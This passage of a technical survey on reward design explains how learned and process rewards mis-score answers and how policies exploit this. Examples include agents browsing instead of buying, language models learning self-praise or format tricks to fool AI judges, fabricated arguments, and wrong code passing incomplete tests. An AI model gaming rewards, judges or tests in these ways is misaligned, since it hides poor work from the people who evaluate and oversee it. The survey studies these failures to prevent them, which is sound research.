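With the fixed weight, the agent inspected more footage and wrote longer reasoning, as the judge preferred, but often failed to deliver a video. The process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. This resembles thinking without solving, but each turn got credit only for its own process score, so the failure can occur without summing scores over later steps. The process reward still helped on the longest type of task, where even the fixed weight improved results from 0.201 to 0.239, and lowering the weight raised them to 0.293.

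The baseline that step scores are compared with can also create a wrong incentive. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate the probability that each step had made progress, then trained a shopping agent on these estimates. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases got low scores and its searches got high ones. When the researchers compared each step's score with the average over all steps, the agent learned to browse instead of buy. Purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes after three updates.

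They fixed this by comparing purchases only with each other and searches only with each other. The step scores then influenced which product the agent bought, and the final reward determined whether it bought anything. With this change, adding step scores raised the success rate from 59.1% to 72.2%. In a second environment with household tasks, the simpler comparison worked well because the actions that complete a task already scored above average. Designers can check for this problem before training by comparing the average scores of different kinds of actions.

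### Sums over criteria

A sum over criteria allows the same kind of compensation within a single answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, train a model to give emotional support in conversations that include images of the user. Automatic scorers rate each answer from 0 to 1 on five criteria. Three concern understanding, namely the visual cues (V), the user's emotion (E) and the situation (S). The other two concern the support strategy (P) and the final response (O). They compare two ways to combine the ratings:

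$$R_{\text{linear}}=\frac{V+E+S+P+O}{5},\qquad R_{\text{gated}}=\frac{V+E+S}{3}\cdot P\cdot O.$$

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 on all three understanding criteria but 0.1 on both strategy and response, and another scores 0.5 on everything. The linear rule gives the first answer a higher reward, 0.58 to 0.50. The gated rule gives the second a higher reward, 0.125 to 0.009, because a poor strategy or response limits the gated reward no matter how well the model understands the user.

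To see how often this matters, Ren and colleagues applied both rules to 1,829 answers to 369 prompts. They singled out answers with an average understanding score of at least 0.6 whose strategy and response scores multiplied to less than 0.1. These weak answers made up 65% of the total:

| | Linear | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the weak answers | 0.4465 | 0.0096 |
| Average reward of all answers | 0.4320 | 0.0349 |
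| Weak answers relative to all answers | 103.4% | 27.6% |
| Prompts where a critical failure got the highest advantage | 14.9% | 11.1% |

A critical failure is an answer in the bottom quarter for strategy or response.

The 103.4% shows that the linear rule didn't penalize the weak answers on average. The shares and averages imply that the remaining 35% of answers had a mean linear reward of about 0.41, below the weak answers' 0.45. But the drop to 27.6% is largely because the researchers chose the group for its small P × O, and the gated rule multiplies by P × O. The drop therefore doesn't show that the gated reward is closer to what people want. If the AI judge wrongly gives a good response a low score, the gated rule will suppress that response too.

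The last row is more relevant to training because it compares answers to the same prompt. The gap there is much smaller, with about 55 prompts under the linear rule and 41 under the gated one. Ren and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.72 between the gated reward and human ratings of overall quality on 150 answers, but no such figure for the linear rule.

The training results modestly support gating. When the researchers removed it, the model's answers differed more from reference answers in how they expressed empathy (the error rose from 0.364 to 0.406). Some measures of similarity to the reference wording got slightly worse, and one got slightly better. None of these measures is a direct human judgment of the two versions.

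### When sums and means are right

A sum is the right rule when each part adds value on its own. The delivery robot from earlier earns +3 for each handover and −1 for each drive. Under the minimum rule, a run with ten deliveries and a run of pointless driving would both score −1. A math proof is different because one invalid step can make all the others worthless.

The minimum also depends on the exact step rewards, which often can't be worked out from the totals. For example, the terms that potential shaping adds cancel in a sum without a time limit but not in a minimum. With the shaped reward from the earlier doorstep example, delivering a parcel includes a step worth −20, while no step of waiting forever earns less than −3. The minimum rule would therefore favor waiting.

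Noise is a more common problem. Suppose a process reward model has a 5% chance of wrongly giving each correct step a low score, independently of the other steps. A correct solution with 3 steps then has a 14% chance of getting a low minimum, and one with 20 steps has a 64% chance. A single mistaken score of 0.10 instead of 0.95 would lower the mean of the 20 scores by only about 0.04. The minimum therefore puts long correct solutions at a disadvantage unless the scores are very reliable.

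Scoring a solution by its worst step also gives the policy little information about most steps. A solution with five bad steps gets the same score as one with a single bad step if their worst scores are equal. Fixing any step other than the worst doesn't change the score, and the steps after the worst get no credit or blame.

### Which rule works better in practice

The best rule for combining step scores depends partly on what the scores estimate. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that in best-of-n selection, the minimum and the product worked better than the last score for models trained on labels from humans or AI judges. The last score worked much better for models trained on Monte Carlo estimates. This makes sense because the last score in those models estimates the chance of success given the whole solution, while a low early score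 may only mean that the problem looked hard at first. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found that the last score worked best with Monte Carlo labels.

How the combined score is used also matters. With process reward models, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the minimum of the step scores worked well for best-of-n selection, while their product worked well for weighted voting, which pools the scores of solutions with the same final answer.

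Other results suggest that averaging helps when scores are noisy. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scored each step for validity and redundancy. The minimum validity score clearly beat both kinds of mean. For redundancy, the means did slightly better than the score of the most redundant step, perhaps because the redundancy scores were less accurate. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that, with noisy automatic labels, the minimum and the product did worse than rules that emphasize high scores, including the maximum.

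In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), however, the maximum did poorly, and the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The researchers still chose the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which tests models that reason about images, the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules. Gadetsky and colleagues' model estimates whether steps are correct, yet they got slightly better results from the last score than from the product, so the type of label doesn't determine which rule to use.

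Nearly all of this evidence concerns choosing among finished solutions, where the policy can't adapt to the rule. Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures when training Qwen2.5-7B. The average score was 45.6 with T = 0.1, and 42.8 with both T = 0.01, which is almost an exact minimum, and T = 1. A slightly softened minimum may work better than a strict one. But these appear to be single runs, and the five benchmark scores listed for T = 0.1 match those of the main run without final-answer rewards, so one entry may be mislabeled.

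## Which local errors does an optimizing policy exploit?

The damage from an error in a reward model depends on where the error occurs in the ranking and on how the policy is optimized. For best-of-n selection, we can calculate the damage exactly.

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers to a prompt are the worst possible, but the reward model gives them the top score and ranks all the others correctly. About 2% of random pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) contain exactly one bad answer, and the reward model gets only those pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-n picks a bad answer whenever at least one of the n samples is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

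Now consider a second reward model that gives the lowest score to the best 1% of answers and ranks the rest correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is also 98%. This table compares the average quality of the picks, measured as a percentile among all the model's answers:

| n | Chance that the first model picks a bad answer | Quality with a perfect reward | Quality, worst 1% scored highest | Quality, best 1% scored lowest |
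|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 80 | 77 | 79 |
| 16 | 15% | 94 | 80 | 93 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 | 37 | 98 |

Underrating the best answers lowers the best-of-n pick by one percentile point at every n, but overrating the worst answers lowers it more as n grows. From about n = 70, the picks are worse than random ones. Pairwise accuracy counts mistakes everywhere in the ranking, while best-of-n depends almost entirely on the answers ranked highest.

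### What an average error can guarantee

Best-of-n can only pick an answer from its n samples, so it makes any answer at most n times as likely as the original policy does. Much of the recent theory builds on this bound.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by its mean squared error ε² on the original policy's answers. When the reward model picks the best of n answers, the mean squared error on the picked answers is at most nε², so the average error is at most √(nε²). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the bad 1% of answers get a 1 instead of a 0, ε² is 0.01. The average error is then at most 0.2 for n = 4, 0.4 for n = 16 and 1, the largest possible error, for n = 100. The actual average errors are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.63.

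Their full result compares best-of-n with some better policy π*. If n is large enough, the intended reward lost is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where C is large if π* favors answers that the original policy rarely gives. The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to include an overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss really does grow like the second term, so a small average error can't make a large n safe.

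*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replaces squared error with pairwise error, the share of random pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly. The paper bounds the loss in win rate, where win rate is the chance that the picked answer beats a fresh answer from the original policy. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the part of the bound due to reward errors is n times the pairwise error. For the example above, this part is 0.08 at n = 4 and 0.32 at n = 16. At n = 100 it is 2, which is again uninformative because a win rate can't fall by more than 1.

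A small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss in average reward, because a win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous and the others differ only in style, misranking the dangerous one barely changes the pairwise error.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable average reward even with the best choice of n, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is close to optimal for win rate if n is well chosen. Both papers find that it fails when n is too large, and both propose methods that limit how strongly a high score can favor an answer. Sriraman and Block's method samples many answers and picks one at random from the top 1/M. With M = 10 in the example, a tenth of the picks are bad however many answers the system samples, and the average quality is 86. Ordinary best-of-n reaches at most about 82 here, with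 nine or ten answers. But the designer has to choose M without knowing how common the bad answers are.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound based on the largest error instead of the average. The bound can stay finite as n grows, but it is of little use if even one answer is badly overrated.

Random noise can cause the same failure as a systematic mistake. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct and scores in each group are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. A random correct answer beats a random incorrect one 81% of the time. Scores above 4 are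 equally common in both groups, but scores above 6 are about 43 times as common among incorrect answers. The highest-scoring answer in a large enough sample will therefore usually be incorrect, even though correct answers score higher on average.

When the top answers are nearly tied, a tiny error in the reward can decide which one the policy prefers. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can then make the optimal policy jump from one answer to another. If a reward checks only the final result, for example, it scores a sound argument and a fabricated one equally when they reach the same result, and a bonus of 0.001 for brevity could make the optimal policy always fabricate. Adding a reward for randomness (entropy regularization) prevents such jumps. If probabilities are proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the reward, the bonus changes the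 odds between the two answers by only 1%. However, the policy also gives worse answers more often.

### What gradient training reinforces

Reinforcement learning shifts probability between answers gradually, so it matters how likely an answer is at the start. Shang and colleagues analyze this for a softmax policy, which gives each answer a number called a logit and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that number. In the simplest case, where no two answers share features, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

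$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}_t(y)=\pi_t(y)\,A_t(y).$$

Training pushes on an answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage under the learned reward. A likely answer with a modest advantage can therefore gain probability faster than a rare answer with a large one.

For example, suppose a policy starts with a 1% chance of giving the best answer and a 30% chance of giving a mediocre one. The other 69% is spread over many bad answers. The second half of the table shows what happens if the reward wrongly scores the mediocre answer as bad:

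| | Best answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| Correct reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1.44 | 1.24 | −0.56 |
| Pull | 0.014 | 0.372 | −0.386 in total |
| Reward with the error | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1.98 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Pull | 0.020 | −0.006 | −0.014 in total |

With the correct reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best answer's. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes less likely, even though it has the largest advantage. When the reward contains the error, only the best answer gains.

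Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A policy concentrated on one answer changes very slowly, because nearly all its samples get the same reward. They use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect:

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy can end up giving the bad answer |
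| A bad but likely answer gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy may get stuck on it for a long time |
| The wrong score is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The answer's advantage is negative, so it loses probability |
| The answer is very unlikely at the start | Benign for a while | Its pull is close to zero |
| A mediocre but likely answer gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy doesn't get stuck on it |

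There are exceptions. Underrating the best answer can be harmful because the policy may never learn to produce it. When answers share features, making one more likely can also make a similar answer with a low score more likely. And rewarding a mediocre answer that is very similar to the best one may help the policy learn the best one.

The effect of an error also depends on the optimizer. An answer that is wrongly scored highest, and that the policy produces once in a thousand samples on average, barely affects early gradient training, but best-of-1,000 would pick it 63% of the time. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up gradient training but doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks when the sample contains a better one.

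Shang and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. In those cases, rewarding only fully correct answers could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work well. But in some cases with unequal constraints, half credit taught both quickly, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

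The theory covers a single prompt with a finite set of answers and a linear softmax policy, whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. It also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. In a real language model, training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and an answer that never appears in a sample has no direct influence. The experiments suggest that the main idea holds despite these differences, but they don't establish how long a real model would stay stuck.

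### Accuracy that accounts for harm

Ordinary ranking accuracy penalizes every misranked example equally. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy ignores a misranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average score V̄ on that prompt. An example counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\{\,r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\,\},$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and the y⁻ are the rejected ones. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 3. If the policy's average is 4, the mistake doesn't count, because training would make both answers less likely. If the average is 2.5, it does.

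They tested this measure by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the intended reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in intended reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible improvement than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. But the rank correlation between harm-aware accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

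If a test set contains only answers worse than what the policy now writes, the reward model may score nearly all of them below the policy's average. It then gets close to 100% under this definition, although the test barely measures how it ranks the policy's own answers.

They also tried giving more weight to examples whose answers the policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. The weighting was mild because they used the average probability per token to avoid favoring short answers. If two 200-token answers have average token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the first is over a billion times as likely as the second but gets only 11% more weight. The result is therefore weak evidence against weighting by probability in general.

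### Judge biases in rubric training

Adding known errors to a reward shows more directly which ones get exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this with rubric training, in which an AI judge scores answers against a list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, with four of these biases for each, using GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

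The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The odds ratio in this table comes from the first 60 training steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
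| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Blessing phrases | – | Not exploited |
| Healthcare | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Healthcare | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Healthcare | A specific format | – | Not exploited |

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the policy didn't exploit the last bias in each group because the feature was rare in that task, and that longer training might have changed this. The explanation fits the pull equation, since an answer with almost no probability has almost no pull.

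The timing also fits. Even without the bonus, training reinforces a feature that correlates with good answers. If the feature correlates with bad answers, their lower scores offset part of the bonus and reduce the advantage. Six runs give only suggestive evidence, but the pattern also held in further runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, the model produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the share of answers with the format from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps whatever the size of the bonus.

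Exploiting a bias also made the models worse at the intended task. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Training without an added bias raised the score to 33.3, while the three models that exploited a bias fell to between 23.7 and 27.3.

Rubrics can also fail without any added bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with weak judges produced score gains that a panel of stronger judges didn't confirm. Training with stronger judges reduced the problem, but answers still became more complete while becoming less accurate, less concise and less relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make such rewards harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria,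 so their scores remain comparable.

### Extreme scores and correlated rewards

To limit exploitation, designers penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, and they usually measure that movement with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors decreases more slowly than any decaying exponential.

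Suppose the original policy has a 1/t² chance of producing an answer with a learned score above t. Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers raises the average score by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015. The other 99,999 answers stay the same, so the intended reward may hardly change. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10.

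If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty does increase the intended reward, and if that reward is unbounded, it increases without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Their theorem shows only that harmful policies with a low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them. A score from 0 to 1 can't have a heavy tail, but best-of-n can still exploit it, as the opening example shows.

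A follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), proves that a different penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, keeps the learned reward from growing without limit for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the learned and intended rewards on the original policy's behavior. They define reward hacking as optimizing a positively correlated reward and ending up with less intended reward than the original policy. With each reward's improvement measured in its own standard deviations, they prove that

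$$\text{intended improvement}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{learned improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The χ² divergence is the ratio of new to old probabilities, averaged over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy favors behavior that was rare under the old one.

We can apply this to the opening example. If both rewards are percentiles, their correlation is 0.94, and best-of-n has a χ² divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1:

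| n | χ² divergence | Guaranteed average quality | Actual average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 70 | 77 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 69 | 80 |
| 100 | 49 | 29 | 37 |

A correlation of 0.94 thus guarantees an improvement over random picking (50) for the two smaller samples but not for the largest.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the learned reward was average speed, and the policy raised it by blocking the on-ramps to a highway. Without a penalty for departing from the original policy, the intended reward fell below the original policy's in all five environments. In a simulation of insulin dosing, it fell from −73 to −599. The usual KL penalty on actions brought it back to −73, and a χ² penalty on the combinations of states and actions that the policy visits raised it to −48. For a language model, the two penalties gave similar results (16.8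 and 16.9, up from 16.4). The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the intended reward, which a designer normally couldn't do.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. It reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Weighting errors by the policy's chance of reaching them

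An auditor who has found several kinds of overrated answers can rank them for gradient training by

$$\text{weight}=\text{probability}\times\text{learned advantage}\times\text{intended loss}.$$

An error's pull is the frequency of answers with that error times their advantage, with a negative advantage counted as zero. Its weight is the pull times the intended reward lost when the policy gives such an answer instead of its average one. Suppose flattery occurs in 5% of answers, with an advantage of 0.2 and a loss of 0.3, and invented citations occur in 0.1% of answers, with an advantage of 2 and a loss of 1. The weights are 0.003 and 0.002, so flattery ranks first, although each invented citation does more harm. For best-of-n, the auditor should replace the pull with the chance that such an answer appears in the sample and gets the top score.

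*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a similar rule to predict which kinds of non-answer a policy will learn to use to fool an AI judge. It multiplies how often the policy produces each kind by how often the judge accepts it. The researchers controlled the first factor by fine-tuning policies on data that contained each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They tested the exact strings the policy tended to write, because a string's acceptance rate could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. An auditor who tested typical examples of each kind could therefore miss the string that training will reinforce.

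A low weight at the start may only mean that the problem will appear later. In the simple version of Shang and colleagues' model, the probability p of a rare answer grows at a rate of about p²A while its advantage A stays constant and other answers gain little. Starting from p₀, this gives

$$p(t)=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0At},$$

which stays small for a long time and then rises sharply as t approaches 1/(p₀A). If we treat each kind of answer as a single answer, flattery takes off after about 100 units of training time and invented citations after about 500. Other improvements can prevent this by raising the policy's average score, which lowers the advantage. Shang and colleagues' guarantee that errors on rare answers are benign reflects the same problem, because the probability it allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

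Training often amplifies errors that the model already makes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models that learned to program from an incomplete set of tests. In 12% to 14% of the groups of answers with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before this training. An auditor can find such errors before training by sampling programs from the model and checking the passing ones more strictly.

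But the initial rate isn't enough to predict when exploitation will take over. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin exploiting a reward at very different times depending on the training setup, and that a policy that rarely exploits the reward at first can discover the exploit and quickly amplify it. Earlier fine-tuning matters too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model fine-tuned before reinforcement learning cheated in a different way from one that wasn't, though the two models also differed in size.

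Auditors should therefore repeat the measurement during training, using fresh answers from the current policy. They can miss rare kinds of answers if the sample is too small. If a kind of answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 answers.

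## Can a distance between reward functions guarantee a good policy?

In principle, it can. For some distances between reward functions, a theorem guarantees that if the learned reward is close enough to the intended reward, a policy optimized for the learned reward loses little of the intended reward. But "close enough" can mean a correlation above 0.999, and an auditor has to know the intended reward to measure the distance.

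The alternative to measuring a distance is to train a policy on the learned reward and see what it does, but this takes a lot of compute and tests the reward in only one environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. If the learned reward has B and C in the wrong order, the trained agent still goes to A and looks fine. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state.

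### Comparing whole runs

The simplest way to compare two reward functions directly is to correlate their returns, which Gleave and colleagues use as a baseline. This misses errors in the rewards for individual steps when those errors cancel within the logged runs, as in the delivery robot example. The correlation can also be misleading when runs start in different states, because potential shaping shifts each run's return by an amount that depends on its starting state.

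Two unrelated rewards might each have returns with a standard deviation of 1, in a task with two equally common starting states. Shaping both rewards with a potential that is 10 higher in one starting state than in the other gives their returns a correlation of 25/26, or 0.96, but doesn't change the best policy for either reward. Equivalent rewards can also have weakly correlated returns. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line toward a target, two equivalent rewards had a return distance of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37.

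Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the intended returns with a person's ranking of runs. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Shaping provably can't affect the coefficient if the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states and have no time limit.

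In their example, a car earns 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A driver who crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, while most people would do the opposite. The reward matches most people's ranking on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The one disagreement matters a lot because this reward favors driving over parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

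The coefficient weights all pairs equally, but an optimized policy depends mostly on which runs rank highest. With 12 runs and no ties, reversing the order of the top three changes only 3 of 66 pairs and lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.91.

Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps people. In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world with food and water. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same measure that the researchers used to judge the policies, so a real expert's ranking would probably help less.

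Muslimani, Du and colleagues set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by one researcher's judgments of video clips. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who saw the coefficient, and 20% for the five who didn't (p = 0.042). The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

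They also trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient, which limits the influence of any one badly misranked pair. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this cut average lap times from 277.7 seconds with the usual cross-entropy loss to 270.7 seconds. In the landing task, the difference was not statistically significant (70% against 50%).

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used the coefficient in place of training a policy for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and traffic control, where training is slow. They argue that a large, diverse set of runs tests how a reward ranks all behavior, not just what it ranks highest. But the 500 runs they used for each comparison came from policies being trained on the intended reward, which makes those policies unlikely to try tricks that a faulty reward would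 encourage, like blocking on-ramps.

### Building a distance from single steps

To catch errors that totals hide, Gleave and colleagues compare rewards step by step. Their distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Shaping would distort a direct correlation of step rewards, so EPIC first removes it:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

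The lowercase letters denote the step being scored, and the capital letters denote states and actions drawn independently at random. Shaping lowers the reward of every step out of state s by the potential of s. This lowers the average reward of those steps by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The average for steps out of s′ cancels the change due to the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

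For example, suppose the delivery robot can only move between the depot and the doorstep or wait, and all of these steps have an intended reward of 0. With the earlier potential (30 at the doorstep, γ = 0.9), moving to the doorstep gets 27 and moving back gets −30. Waiting gets 0 at the depot and −3 at the doorstep. The average reward is 13.5 for steps out of the depot, −16.5 for steps out of the doorstep, and −1.5 overall. The formula turns the 27 back into

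$$27+0.9\times(-16.5)-13.5-0.9\times(-1.5)=0.$$

The other three steps also come out at 0.

The auditor then computes the correlation of the two cleaned-up rewards over a coverage distribution of steps and converts it to a distance with the same formula as for returns. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that a trained policy wouldn't show. In one grid world, two rewards had the same best policy as long as the agent always moved where it intended, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. The best policies differed once the agent could slip, because one of the rewards penalized falling off a cliff.

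The main experiment used a maze in which the agent has to go around a wall. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards from numerical labels, from preferences, and from demonstrations using two versions of a method called AIRL. They also designed a reward, Mirage, to fool the test. It matches the intended reward except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured EPIC on runs by a random policy, by an expert, and by a mixture of the two:

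| Reward | EPIC, random runs | EPIC, expert runs | EPIC, mixture | Intended return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the intended reward got −5.2. EPIC separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones under every coverage distribution, and the good ones also trained good policies in a second maze with the wall moved. The return correlation distance was much less stable, rising for the preference-based reward from 0.025 on random runs to 0.360 on expert runs.

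Mirage shows how much the comparison depends on which states the data covers. On random runs it looked like the best reward in the table, with a correlation above 0.999, because those runs rarely reach the remote spot. The fault showed up with the mixture of expert and random actions, because the expert's actions often took the agent around the wall and the random ones then took it off the direct path. An auditor who doesn't know where the fault is can't be sure of choosing a mixture that reveals it.

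### Putting numbers into the regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}.$$

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the intended reward. The coverage constant K must be large enough that, at any time, neither reward's optimal policy takes any step more than K times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution.

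Suppose the distance is 0.1, so the correlation is 0.98. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and a reward norm of 1, the bound is 16 × 10 × 100 × 0.1 = 1,600. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The bound therefore guarantees nothing. Keeping everything else the same gives:

| Guaranteed regret | Distance needed | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
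| 200 (the maximum anyway) | 0.0125 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 0.00125 | 0.999997 |

None of the learned rewards in the maze came near the second row, including those that trained good policies.

A coverage constant K of 10 is also optimistic. In a finite environment, if the auditor weights all possible steps equally, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000. The auditor could reduce K by concentrating on steps that the optimal policies take, but that requires finding the optimal policy for the learned reward, which the distance was supposed to make unnecessary. Mirage's optimal policy spends its time where the random runs almost never go, so K is huge and the example doesn't contradict the theorem.

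Real failures can occur at the distances that researchers report, although a loose bound doesn't itself mean that the true regret is large. In the earlier three-state example, the learned reward is wrong only about the middle state (1 instead of −1), but it leads to the worst possible policy. When a reward depends only on the state, removing the shaping leaves just the differences between states, so EPIC is based on the plain correlation between the two rewards. If the five possible transitions count equally, the distance is 0.056. That is almost the same as the distance of 0.057 on the mixed runs for the preference-based reward in the maze, which trained a near-expert policy.

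### Using the environment's dynamics

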